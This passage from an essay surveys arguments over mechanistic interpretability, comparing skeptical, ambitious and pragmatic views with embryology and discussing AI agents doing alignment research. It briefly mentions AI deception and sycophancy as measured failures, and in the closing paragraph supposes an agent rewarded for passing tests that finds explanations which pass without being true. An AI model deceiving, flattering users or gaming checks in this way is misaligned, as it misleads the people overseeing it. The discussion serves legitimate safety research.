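In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the argument's conclusion. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or a mind, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that the parts don't have on their own. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

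Their best argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

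Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. They cite a method for highlighting the important parts of an image whose output barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. They also cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at different text. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and it worked less well after a slight change to the format of the task. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor and steer models.

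Williams and colleagues reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't require explaining a system by its smallest parts, because mechanisms exist at many levels. The history of embryology supports this reply. Biologists' mechanistic explanation of the fly's segments used genes and gradients, not atoms.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that we can't learn much from studying a model's separate parts, because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. Driesch made a similar mistake about sea urchins. Biologists later needed only two proteins, Nodal and Lefty, to explain how a zebrafish embryo keeps its proportions after losing cells.

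The compression argument is stronger, but it counts only against short explanations of a whole system. Biologists can't explain the frog in one paragraph, but they manage with a large literature that they consult as needed. That literature can't support a guarantee, because nobody can show that it is complete. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative has the same weakness, because a direction for honesty is also a summary and can fail on unusual cases.

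Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from interpretability work. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used their method for looking inside image networks to find a better network, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples refute the claim that interpretability has achieved almost nothing. But most of the improvements made models more capable, which is different from showing that a model is safe.

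### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

People who think interpretability is worth pursuing disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the goal should still be to understand networks fully. Gao compares this to using a debugger to see what software is doing, and less ambitious methods to changing settings until a fault goes away. Someone who knows why a fix works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, including in future models very different from today's.

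Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022 researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient in a sentence. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they used new models trained to have few connections, and Gao accepts that this makes the comparison less direct. Networks trained this way may also not resemble the ones people use.

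Leo Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. One commenter thinks full understanding is out of reach even for a single question, because a complete answer has to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change the answer.

Nanda's team once shared the ambitious goal but has given it up. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and he sees no realistic way to reach the strong guarantees that some people want. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem whose solution would be evidence of progress towards safety. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they copied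 activations. The team learned much more when it later tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar text, but this mostly proved false.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, are boring but work. The aim is to collect imperfect checks that together make people more confident in a model.

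Both camps can find support in embryology. In 1991 a large trial showed that folic acid taken around conception prevents most recurrences of spina bifida and related defects, in which the neural tube fails to close. Doctors still can't fully explain why it works. This pragmatic success came from measuring the outcome that mattered, which was whether the defects recurred.

A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. The gene *hedgehog* is an example. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus reported it in 1980 because fly larvae without it had strange skins. Through it, other researchers found a signalling system that is overactive in a common skin cancer, and in 2012 American regulators approved a drug that blocks that system. No proxy task for cancer would have led anyone to study the hooks on a fly larva's skin. But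 the drug was approved 32 years after the gene was reported, and a model may be in use for less than a year.

### Research by AI systems

If interpretability can only progress as fast as embryology did, researchers will always be describing models that nobody uses any more. The best reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems can now do some of the research.

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is impressive work of the kind the pragmatic camp wants. But an agent can lower a model's sycophancy score without finding out what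 caused the sycophancy, and people already knew how to measure these failures.

Current systems seem much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would score 50 percent on average, give or take about 5 points with so few pairs, so 60 percent is better than chance but not by much. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reported a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it. A test this small can't settle the matter, but the results give no sign that this kind of judgement improves as models get better at other things.

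Poor judgement of this kind held embryologists back for decades at a time. An automated laboratory in the 1930s could have tested thousands of chemicals on newt ectoderm and reported many successes, all as misleading as methylene blue. Automation would have helped much more with the Heidelberg screen, where the question was already a good one and most of the work was breeding flies and looking at skins.

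Interpretability has plenty of work of the second sort. Agents can describe neurons, silence parts of a network in combinations that no person would have time to try, and check every prediction of a proposed circuit. They don't need good taste for this, because the network's response shows whether each prediction was right. People would still have to choose tests that a wrong explanation would fail, and an agent rewarded for passing them may find explanations that pass without being true.
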